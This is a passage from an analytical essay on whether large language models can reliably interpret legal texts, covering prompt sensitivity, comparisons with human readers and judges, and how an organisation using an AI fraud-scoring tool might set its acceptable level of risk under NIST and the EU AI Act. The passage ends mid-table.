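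Most of the other models did much worse, and not only because of the awkward wordings. Even without the four wordings that most often produced a different answer from the rest, the models gave the same answer to the remaining five in only a third of cases. For the largest Llama models, made by Meta, changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of scenarios in which they said John was covered by about 45 percentage points.

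Choi tested rewordings that a judge might make without noticing. He took five contract disputes from an article in favour of AI interpretation and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each question. Scher reports that GPT-4o sometimes gave one answer with complete confidence, then the opposite answer with equal confidence when the paraphrase changed slightly. This is more troubling than confusion over double negatives, because nobody would think either paraphrase was a trick question.

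### How closely the models match ordinary readers

Chief Justice Roberts suggested in court that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Purushothama and colleagues had data close to such a poll, because an earlier study had asked more than 1,300 American English speakers about the same 138 scenarios, with about 30 people judging each one.

An LLM assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. The researchers used these probabilities to measure how strongly each model favoured the answer that the insurance applied. They then checked whether a model gave that answer a higher probability when more people thought the insurance applied.

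They fitted a straight line relating each model's lean to human opinion and reported R², the share of the variation in human opinion between scenarios that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 for the plainest wording. A large Llama model with extra training in following instructions reached 0.52, and none of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27 under any wording.

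The researchers also used each model's lean to predict whether most people would say the insurance applied. GPT-4's predictions were right for 83% of the scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have been right for 61%, because most people favoured the policyholder in 84 of the 138 scenarios. GPT-4 therefore made fewer than half as many errors as that simple guess. The 83% slightly overstates the accuracy a judge could expect, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" predictions using the human answers, which a judge would not have.

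Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the bath cracks. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. GPT-4 leaned strongly towards saying she was covered, but only 17% of people agreed.

Purushothama and colleagues argue that being wrong about one scenario in six defeats the purpose of the tool. That depends partly on the alternative, and they did not test how well a judge with a dictionary would predict the same majorities. One person's intuition might do no better. But Newsom hoped that the quantity of training data would give LLMs an advantage, and the experiment found little sign of it.

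The experiment is weaker evidence about today's systems. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial stage of learning to predict text, because the legal argument depends on that stage. They included the oldest model, GPT-2, as a low reference point. They also counted the first word of each reply as the answer, so the models could not reason through the policy first.

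However, *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) provides evidence that some models track how ordinary people judge whether conduct is reasonable. A model could therefore reflect public opinion reasonably well on one kind of legal question and poorly on another.

### Choosing a prompt to get the wanted answer

If small changes in wording can reverse an AI system's answer, a lawyer can keep rewording the question until the answer suits her client. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". It is harder to detect than a judge's choice of a convenient dictionary, because anyone can check other dictionaries for the definitions the judge ignored, but the other side will not see the prompts the lawyer discarded.

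A judge could also bias a chatbot's reading by accident. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, deliberately tried to make chatbots give biased readings, and found that extremely subtle changes in a judge's prompt could lead to opposite results. Coan and Surden (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, report similar sensitivity in constitutional questions, where the outputs also changed in response to counterarguments. We would want a judge to give way to a good counterargument, but a model may also give way to a poor one, in which case its answer depends on who prompted it last.

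The same thing could happen at the benefits office. The supplier might ask an LLM whether sorting claims before a caseworker looks at them is "preparatory", while a claimant's lawyer might ask whether a score that decides who waits three weeks for money is "preparatory". Both would be describing the same tool accurately, and each might get an answer that supports their position.

Waldon and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses an LLM for interpretation should record the settings, try several models and prompts, check specific claims independently and involve experts. They also think judges should stop asking chatbots directly what a legal term means. A judge could instead ask for arguments she has overlooked and assess them herself. The instability matters much less in that case, because if different prompts produce different arguments, she can consider them all.

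The choice of model can matter even more than the choice of wording. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading AI systems gave more than 158,000 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time. The experiment tested advice about what to do, not interpretation of a text, but it suggests that one system's consistent answer is weak evidence of what the law is, because another system may give the opposite answer almost as consistently.

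Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that LLMs are not yet fit for use by judges. They distinguish reliability from what they call the epistemic gap, which is whether an AI system's output measures meaning at all. A model might define "landscaping" the same way however the question is worded, and its definition might still differ from how people use the word. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that chatbots draw mostly on what people have written about words, for example in dictionaries and online arguments, and much less on how people use them. If so, a judge who consults a chatbot because her dictionaries disagree may be getting a blend of those same dictionaries.

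Grimmelmann and colleagues go further and describe AI interpretation as a simulacrum with "no necessary relationship" to the realities of meaning. The insurance results suggest that this is too pessimistic if it means the outputs contain no useful information, because an R² of 0.60 is not a coincidence. The results do support their more modest claim that persuasive writing does not prove sound reasoning, since GPT-4 could presumably have written a fluent paragraph explaining why paint from a bath is water from an internal source.

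### Whether a model notices that a text is ambiguous

An official who plans to send only the unclear rules to a lawyer needs to know which rules are unclear. Scher tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could help identify them, using eight recent cases in which judges on the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeal court, had stated whether the disputed text was ambiguous. For each case, Scher wrote out the question of interpretation, had another AI system paraphrase it 100 times, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate its confidence in a "yes" from 0 to 100. He interpreted an average near 0 or 100 to mean that the model treated the text as clear, and an average further from both to mean that it treated the text as ambiguous.

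GPT-4 Turbo's assessment matched the court's in four of the eight cases. Random guessing would be expected to do as well, but eight cases are too few to conclude much from the total.

Even some of the cases where the model matched the court look doubtful. Amazon workers in Oregon claimed pay for time spent queuing at security checks, and the court found the state's definition of working time ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo's average rating of 66 seemed to match that finding, but its individual ratings clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so some paraphrases produced a confident "no" and others a confident "yes". In a case about unpaid estate tax, the court and the model both treated the provision as clear but read it in opposite ways.

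The most worrying error came in a case about crop insurance. The judges found "farming activity" ambiguous, and so accepted the interpretation of the government body that runs the scheme. GPT-4 Turbo gave an average rating of 98, with no sign that the term was ambiguous. Scher describes a similar result from Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two leading supporters of AI interpretation. The models they tested answered that a loan agreement clearly ruled out early repayment, but the court had found the agreement ambiguous. An official who got either answer would have no reason to consult a lawyer, and would not learn that someone else was entitled to decide what the text meant.

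Scher's test put the model at a disadvantage in some ways. For example, Scher asked what "charged with" means in an extradition treaty without supplying the rest of the treaty, though the court had relied on its other provisions and on similar treaties. The court's findings are also an imperfect standard for grading the model. In three of the eight cases, the judges disagreed about whether the text was ambiguous, so an answer that differed from the majority's sometimes matched another judge's.

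### When the law has a correct answer

AI systems look much stronger in experiments that test whether they follow established law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case varied in whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran could not find a prompt that made the model decide more like a judge.

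In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, the same researchers gave GPT-5 a problem that 61 federal judges had already tried. A car accident had links to more than one state, and the court had to choose which state's law to apply. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, some participants decided the case under a Wyoming rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others decided it under a South Dakota standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took that to be the state where both drivers lived.

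According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran also tested six other models:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
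| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges scored very badly, partly because of how their answers were marked. The "correct" answer under South Dakota's standard depended on an assumption by Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original experiment. A judge who weighed the connections differently would be marked as having failed to follow the law. Posner and Saran accept that standards leave judges some freedom, and suggest that judges may seem inconsistent because they are deliberately trying to avoid unjust results.

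The experiment gives that suggestion only limited support. Computertrends reports that neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party this time, so sympathy doesn't explain why the judges departed from the expected answer. Some of them were just mistaken. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors and the AI models made none.

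GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a settled rule accurately, but not that it is good at settling an unclear one. In the Wyoming cases, the researchers could test for accuracy as well as consistency because they could mark each ruling against an answer that lawyers accept. There is no agreed answer to what "preparatory task" means in the AI Act, so if GPT-5 gave the same interpretation a thousand times, we would know only that it was consistent. The small Llama model that found cover in all 138 insurance scenarios was consistent too. Consistency has some value, because people with identical claims should get identical rulings, but a bad interpretation can be applied as consistently as a good one.

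A perfect score under the South Dakota standard may even be a problem. If the standard leaves room for different conclusions, a model that always reaches the same one hides an ambiguity that the judges' disagreement would have revealed.

Posner interprets the AI systems as *formalists*, meaning that they follow the rules regardless of whether the result seems fair. He means this as a criticism. He told his audience that law students reason in much the same way, and asked, "would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks that AI systems learn an "official story" from published opinions, in which judges always reason from rules to results, and never learn what actually led the judges to their decisions. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the real causes of its decision. If he is right that published opinions tell an official story, the same doubt applies to the reasons judges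 give.

He would keep people in charge of close cases even if the choice were arbitrary: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is a claim about who should decide, so improving the models' scores would not address it.

### Disagreement among human readers

People also disagree about unclear texts, so it would be unfair to fault an AI system merely for not matching a single human reading. Choi asked eight LLMs and 1,007 people the same questions about ordinary meaning. Scher reports that the models' agreement score was 0.051, where a score near zero means that one model's answer hardly helps to predict another's. The people agreed more, but their score was still low, at 0.285.

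The models in these studies also gave different answers when only the wording of a question changed. People may do this as well. Scher notes that survey respondents tend to think harder about the first option they see and to give the answer they think will look good. Human participants in the insurance study saw only one version of the question, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their answers if the researchers had added a "not". A fair comparison would put all nine wordings to people. They would probably do better than most of the models, but GPT-4 might not be far behind them.

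Disagreement between people is often informative. When 17% of readers think a policy covers Belinda's paint and 83% think it doesn't, a judge learns roughly how common the minority reading is. When judges split, the dissenting judge normally publishes her reasons, which lawyers can use in later cases. Inconsistent answers from a model are harder to interpret, because they may mean that the term is unclear or only that the model handles negation poorly. A user who asks once also won't see the inconsistency.

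### What newer models change

The choice-of-law results contradict the common criticism that LLMs are too erratic to apply a legal rule correctly. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on those cases, but GPT-5 made no mistakes. Some of Scher's findings may also be out of date because models have improved. GPT-4 Turbo apparently misread a statute about officers who can "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests" as requiring all three powers, and a model that can handle two states' choice-of-law doctrines seems unlikely to make the same mistake.

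Newer models also explain the law well. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI system's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence of legal knowledge and clear writing, but only indirect evidence of good judgement on open questions, because a professor can prefer an answer that is better explained even if it is wrong.

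The Vanderbilt experiment, however, supports Choi's finding that different models give different answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are much more capable than most of the systems he criticised, yet they disagreed almost as much as two advisers can. Greater ability has not led models to agree on questions that involve choosing between legal philosophies.

None of these experiments tests whether a 2026 model's answers change across the nine wordings or Choi's paraphrases, how such a model compares with ordinary readers, or whether it notices the ambiguities that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4's relative steadiness in 2025 gives some reason to expect improvement, and the choice-of-law scores give more. But insurance terms and road accidents differ somewhat from the AI Act, whose disputed phrases are newer and more technical, and have little case law interpreting them.

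Courts could run these tests themselves. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models. A regulator could test models on its own rules, starting with provisions that courts have recently interpreted, as long as those rulings were not in the models' training data.

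## How a level of acceptable risk is set

Even when the benefits office knows what the AI Act requires of its scoring tool, it must decide how many honest claimants it may delay to catch a given amount of fraud, because the Act does not set a number.

Organisations usually make this kind of decision in two stages. *Risk assessment* is estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Risk acceptance* is deciding that the organisation may run the risk. The supplier's test on old claims is part of the assessment. It showed that, at the high cut-off, the tool would stop 100 fraudulent claims a month and delay 400 honest claimants. No test can show whether 400 is too many, because that depends on the office's *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it has decided to bear.

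Whoever assesses a risk must make some choices about what matters. If an AI system assesses the risk and a person accepts or rejects it, the AI system makes some of those choices.

### Values in the assessment

Suppose 20 of the 400 delayed claimants fall behind with the rent, and two of them lose their homes six months later. An assessor who counts only the office's money would report no harm to claimants. One who counts what happens to claimants during the three-week check would report 400 delays. One who follows claimants and their families for a year would also report two evictions, and perhaps children who had to change schools. All three reports are accurate. The assessors disagree about which harms count, over what period and for whom, and more data would not show which of them was right.

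Using an AI system still involves these choices. The office's records show which claims turned out to be fraudulent but not who missed the rent, so a system trained on them would not account for evictions unless someone decided to collect that information.

Even a count of deaths involves a choice of values. One common formula rates the harm to society from an accident that kills N people as N to the power α. If α is 1, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 1.5, it is ten times as bad. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubted that any such formula could measure how much an accident matters to society. They pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but greatly affected the whole nuclear industry.

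Researchers found that experts' judgements of risk closely follow the estimated number of deaths per year. Laypeople meant something broader by "risk", and also considered things such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. The difference was not just due to ignorance of the facts, because when laypeople were asked to estimate yearly deaths, they gave figures fairly close to the technical estimates.

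In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) distinguishes measuring risk by calculation from measuring it through social and political discussion, and argues that the choice between them determines which harms matter and which experts are heard. He prefers discussion for AI because the technology changes quickly and can work well in one place and badly in another. That is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking number, but the benefits office cannot avoid numbers altogether, because it must hold some claims and pay others. Wherever it draws the line, it treats some probability of fraud as high enough to hold a claim.

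### When a suspicion is strong enough to act on

Decision theory gives a simple formula for that probability. Let *G* be the gain from acting rightly, which here is the money the office saves by stopping a fraudulent claim. Let *D* be the cost of acting wrongly, which is the harm of making an honest claimant wait three weeks. If *p* is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, then holding it gains G with probability p and costs D with probability 1 − p. On average, holding the claim does more good than harm when:

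p × G > (1 − p) × D

Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (D + G) > D, and so:

**p > D / (D + G)**

The formula follows from the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the greater expected value (Jeffrey 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*).

Suppose that stopping a fraudulent claim saves the office 900 euros. If the office treats delaying an honest claimant as a loss of 100 euros, the threshold for holding a claim is a 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%, chance of fraud. If it treats the delay as a loss of 900 euros, the threshold is 50%. A caseworker should therefore hold a claim with a 30% chance of fraud under the first valuation and pay it under the second, even though the facts of the case are the same.

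The office does not strictly need to put a price on the delay, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of D to G. A threshold of 10% means the office would delay up to nine honest claimants to stop one fraudulent claim, while a threshold of 50% means it would delay at most one.

The supplier's figures show how much this matters. At the high cut-off, the office would save 100 × 900 = 90,000 euros a month and delay 400 honest claimants, which is worthwhile only if each delay does less than 225 euros' worth of harm. Moving to the lower cut-off would stop another 40 fraudulent claims, worth 36,000 euros, and delay another 460 honest claimants. That is worthwhile only if a delay costs less than about 78 euros. So if the office values a delay at 50 euros it should choose the lower cut-off, at 100 euros the high one, and at 300 euros neither. (These sums leave out the caseworkers' time,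 which would make every check harder to justify.)

A more accurate tool could make the disagreement over D less important, though it would not show which value is right. If the tool separated fraudulent claims from honest ones without error, the office would never hold an honest claim, and D would not affect any decision. In practice, only one in five claims above the high cut-off is fraudulent, so the office will have many claims like the 30% one.

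### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Scientists may have to make this kind of choice too. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens who worry about how others will use their work.

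He compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug. Under the formula, if wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as rightly accepting it is good, the scientist should be at least 99.9% sure before accepting it. If the ratio for the buckles is nine to one, 90% is enough.

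Jeffrey replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict on whether the vaccine is safe would not suit both. If scientists reported a probability instead, the doctor and the vet could each compare it with their own threshold.

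The same reasoning favours an AI tool that reports "30%" over one that reports "suspicious". The cut-off for "suspicious" already implies a value for D. If the supplier set the lower cut-off as the default and the office kept it, the office would be acting as if three weeks without housing support cost an honest claimant less than 78 euros, perhaps without anyone having discussed it. If the tool reports a probability, the office has to choose the cut-off itself, and claimants can ask how it did so.

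Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so needs enough evidence for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without adding how probable they are.

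Rudner's objection partly applies to the scoring tool. To calculate the 30%, its designers had to decide which past cases counted as fraud, and whether people who frequently moved committed more fraud or were only checked more. Suppose the probability would be 15% under one reasonable set of assumptions and 45% under another. The designers could report the whole range, and an office with a 10% threshold would hold the claim in either case. But an office with a 20% threshold would need to know which assumptions to trust. If the designers choose one set for that office, they also choose which claimants are more likely to suffer from a mistake.

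Other philosophers have sided with Rudner. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* against the view that science should be free of values. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policy makers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. A minister usually needs advice in a form she can use, so somebody has to simplify the evidence.

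Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still good for the office, even though it does not remove every value judgement from the tool. It leaves the largest judgement, the size of D, to the office. The judgements that remain in the tool are smaller, and the supplier can help by stating its assumptions and showing how the probabilities change under different assumptions.

### Learning from the risks people already run

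The office then needs a way to choose its tolerance. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed looking at what people already do, an approach called *revealed preference*. As Slovic and colleagues explain, he assumed that society had found by trial and error an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. A regulator could then use that balance to set limits for new technologies.

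Starr compared death rates with estimated benefits and found that people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed Starr's data and got very different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify only about three and a half times the risk. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would justify about 64 times the risk. The involuntary curve had rested on only four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. The two refitted curves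 also crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them.

The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American by considering how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. They accepted that Starr had properly qualified his results, and worried mainly that others were treating the equations as laws of behaviour.

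Starr's method assumes that existing risks are acceptable. Better data could improve its curves but would not justify that assumption. People may run a risk because they do not know about it or cannot afford to avoid it. Slovic and colleagues report that people who are asked directly tend to say that the current risks of most activities are too high. If those people are right, Starr's method would carry society's past mistakes over to new technologies.

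### Asking people what they would accept

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) used the direct approach, *expressed preference*, by asking members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online.

Some participants first ranked and scored the activities by their risks to society, and others by their benefits. Everyone then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor its risk should change. The researchers defined an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", meaning that making the activity any safer would not be worth what it would take. Participants also rated the activities on nine characteristics, including how voluntary and how controllable the risks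 were.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people ranked the risks in almost the same order as in 1978. Two factors still explained much of how risky an activity seemed: how much dread it caused, and how new or poorly understood it was. Dread had become more influential and more closely connected with risks that people could not choose or control.

The acceptable levels are less convincing. Participants who had started by thinking about risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer on average, while those who had started with benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. The published table also implies that people found the current risk of smoking roughly acceptable but wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer. That may be a sincere opinion, but people may also have found the questions confusing, or the table may contain a mistake. The instructions described the exercise as "a difficult,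 if not impossible, task".

The method assumes that people have a tolerance that a questionnaire can measure, and that the researchers have asked the right people. The League's members and their husbands could answer for themselves, but it is less clear why their answers should determine how much risk is acceptable for a miner. Participants also did not have to pay for the safety they asked for. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) warn in *Risk Within Reason* that people are likely to demand extravagant protection when somebody else bears the cost.

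### Putting a price on risk

*Cost-benefit analysis* makes the cost of reducing a risk explicit by expressing both the cost and the benefit in money. If each of 100,000 residents would pay 20 euros to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from polluted water, together they would pay 2 million euros to prevent one expected death. An analyst would recommend a new filter if it cost less than 2 million euros per death prevented, and recommend against it if it cost more.

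This gives the benefits office a way to estimate D, but the estimate depends on which question it asks claimants. A claimant with little money might be able to pay only 40 euros to avoid a three-week delay, but want 400 euros in compensation to accept one. With G at 900 euros, the first figure gives a threshold of about 4% and the second about 31%. The office would therefore hold a claim with a 20% chance of fraud if it used the first figure, but pay it if it used the second.

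*Risky Business*, a think-tank paper, explains that the right way to price a harm depends on who is entitled to what. If people have a right to clean air, the price of pollution is the compensation they would accept for it. If a factory has a right to pollute, the price is what people would pay to stop it. By the same reasoning, the office has to know whether an honest claimant is entitled to prompt payment before it can price a delay. Cost-benefit analysis takes those rights as given. It also takes people's incomes as given, even though a poor resident will offer less for clean water than a rich one when she values her life just as highly.

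### The British limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines fixed limits with a comparison of costs. It developed the scheme for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and later applied it more widely.

| Yearly risk of death for an individual | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
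| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing more, beyond keeping the risk that low |

"Reasonably practicable" is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

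In a hypothetical factory, 100 workers each face a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year. A new guard on the machines would halve that risk, preventing an average of one death every 40 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £50,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a guard that cost £60,000 a year. The British rule would normally require the guard, because £60,000 is not grossly more than £50,000.

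Engineers can apply the scheme only after someone has chosen the limits. HSE based the limit for workers roughly on the risks in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, so it relied partly on Starr's idea that existing risks show what people will accept. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter, because the public has the risk imposed on it. HSE also set no fixed number for "grossly disproportionate", so the people who apply it must still decide how much extra safety is worth buying.

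### Chosen and imposed risks

A thousand climbers who each run a 1-in-1,000 risk of death can expect one death among them, and so can a thousand villagers if a factory exposes them to the same risk. Most people would accept the climbers' risk more readily than the villagers', and the threshold formula does not explain why, because p, D and G could all be identical.

One explanation is that consent is evidence about harms and benefits. A climber presumably thinks the view is worth the danger, and she knows better than any regulator how much she enjoys climbing. The factory's owners have no comparable evidence about the villagers, who may get little from the factory. On this explanation, consent would matter less if we had another way to find out what the villagers wanted.

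Another explanation is that people have a right to decide which risks to run with their own lives. If so, even an accurate prediction that they would consent cannot replace their consent. A factory owner who correctly predicted that the villagers would agree would still have wronged them by not asking. The same right explains why a surgeon needs permission for an operation even if she is certain the patient would want it.

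However, governments can't require everyone's consent for every public risk. If each villager could veto a road or a power station, the government could build almost nothing, and villagers would face other dangers as a result. Elections, public consultation and compensation partly substitute for consent by letting people influence or benefit from a risk they have not individually accepted.

People can also agree to a risk without having much choice. Otway and Cohen noted that smaller American coal mines generally had more accidents and lower wages than larger ones, although economists often treat higher wages as compensation for dangerous work. A miner who took a job at a small mine had in some sense agreed to the danger, but that doesn't show he thought the pay made up for it.

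The benefits office is more like the factory than the mountain. People apply for housing support because they need it, so applying is poor evidence that they accept the tool. How the delay is distributed also matters. At the high cut-off, 400 honest claimants would each wait three weeks. If the office spread the same total delay over all 9,800 honest claimants, each would wait less than a day. Few would miss the rent because of one day, so the harm would probably be smaller as well as more evenly shared. Because the tool flags people with irregular earnings more often, the same people could also wait again each time they apply.

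### Whether an AI system could infer the office's tolerance

Someone who accepts all this might still propose delegating the choice of D to an AI system. The system could study what the office and its claimants say and do, infer how they value a delay, and set the threshold accordingly. The office's values would then determine the result, and nobody would need to argue about a number.

The formula can work backwards, from caseworkers' decisions to the cost they assign to a delay. If they check every claim they think has at least a 20% chance of being fraudulent and pay the rest, then with G at 900 euros they are treating a delay as costing 225 euros. But the AI system has data only on which claims they checked, not on the probabilities they had in mind. Suppose a caseworker always checks people who have recently moved because she thinks 30% of them are committing fraud, when the true figure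 is 8%. Her choice makes sense if she puts the cost of a delay at anything up to 386 euros. A system that assumed she knew the true figure would infer that she put it at less than 78 euros, mistaking her factual error for a lack of concern about delays.

Otway and Cohen made the same objection to Starr's method, that historical statistics measure how dangerous activities were rather than how dangerous people thought they were. An AI system could reduce this problem by asking caseworkers for their estimates of the danger, but the caseworkers' choices would still show only how they value other people's delays.

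The system could instead ask claimants, and it could interview far more of them than the office's staff could, but the claimants would disagree. Suppose that eight in ten value a delay at 100 euros because they have some savings, and two in ten value it at 2,000 euros because they might lose their homes. The median is 100 euros and the mean is 480 euros, which give thresholds of 10% and about 35%. The claim with a 30% chance of fraud is therefore held if the system uses the median and paid if it uses the mean. The median gives no extra weight to the people with the most to lose, while the mean lets a minority with very strong preferences outweigh everyone else. Some claimants might also object to being treated as suspects at any price.

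The system might avoid averages by setting a separate threshold for each claimant. It could pay people at risk of eviction quickly and check those who can wait more safely. This would reduce the harm, and is the best argument for using AI here. But a careful saver would then wait longer than someone with no savings and the same probability of fraud. The office would have to decide whether that was fair, and claimants would have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties.

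Using rankings instead of amounts causes a different problem. Suppose that three equally large groups vote on the tool:

- Taxpayers want as many checks as possible. They prefer the lower cut-off, then the high one, then no tool.
- Caseworkers would like some help but could not cope with 1,000 checks a month. They prefer the high cut-off, then no tool, then the lower cut-off.
- Claimants do not want the tool. If the office must have it, they would rather it checked widely than singled out a few people, so they prefer no tool, then the lower cut-off, then the high one.

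Two of the three groups prefer the lower cut-off to the higher one, two prefer the higher cut-off to no tool, and two prefer no tool to the lower cut-off. Whichever option the office chooses, a majority of the groups would prefer another option.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking must break at least one of four modest conditions. The method should work whatever rankings people have, put one option above another if everyone does, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and not always copy the same person's ranking. The theorem applies to an AI system as much as to a committee. A system could still combine the rankings if it gave up one condition, but someone would have to choose which one, and that choice could decide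 whether the office buys the tool.

Inferred preferences can still be useful. An AI system could show the office that its past checks imply a value of 78 euros for a delay in housing support and 400 euros for a similar delay in child benefit. The managers might find a good reason for the difference, or they might be embarrassed and change one of the figures. In that case, the record of their past preferences would have helped them decide, but they could not have used it to determine which figure to change.

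## Who sets risk tolerance today and what AI contributes

The main laws and official frameworks for AI call for organisations such as the benefits office to decide what risk is acceptable, but give them little help with choosing the level.

### What the rules leave open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organisations should follow any limits set by their sector or regulator, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. Elsewhere, it makes an organisation's governing authorities responsible for determining its risk tolerance. The closest NIST comes to setting a fixed limit is advising organisations to stop developing or using a system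 if, for example, it is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk.

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition suits a firm risking its own money, but it suits a benefits office badly because claimants would bear most of the risk the office took to achieve its objectives.

The EU AI Act has legal force but is no more specific. Under Article 9 (European Commission's *Article 9* page, text as amended to July 2026), the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test the system against thresholds fixed in advance. The risk that remains (the residual risk) must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement or what level of risk is acceptable.

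In practice, the supplier of the office's scoring tool would have to decide, before the office does, whether delaying 400 honest claimants a month is acceptable, and then tell the office what risks remain. The supplier might try to leave out evictions, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and suppliers don't control landlords. That argument looks weak, since the supplier could design the tool with a higher cut-off, which would delay fewer people.

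*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using older principles, including the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable". This would give the supplier a method, but not a value for a delay.

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, traced who makes the value judgements that the Act requires:

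| Value judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
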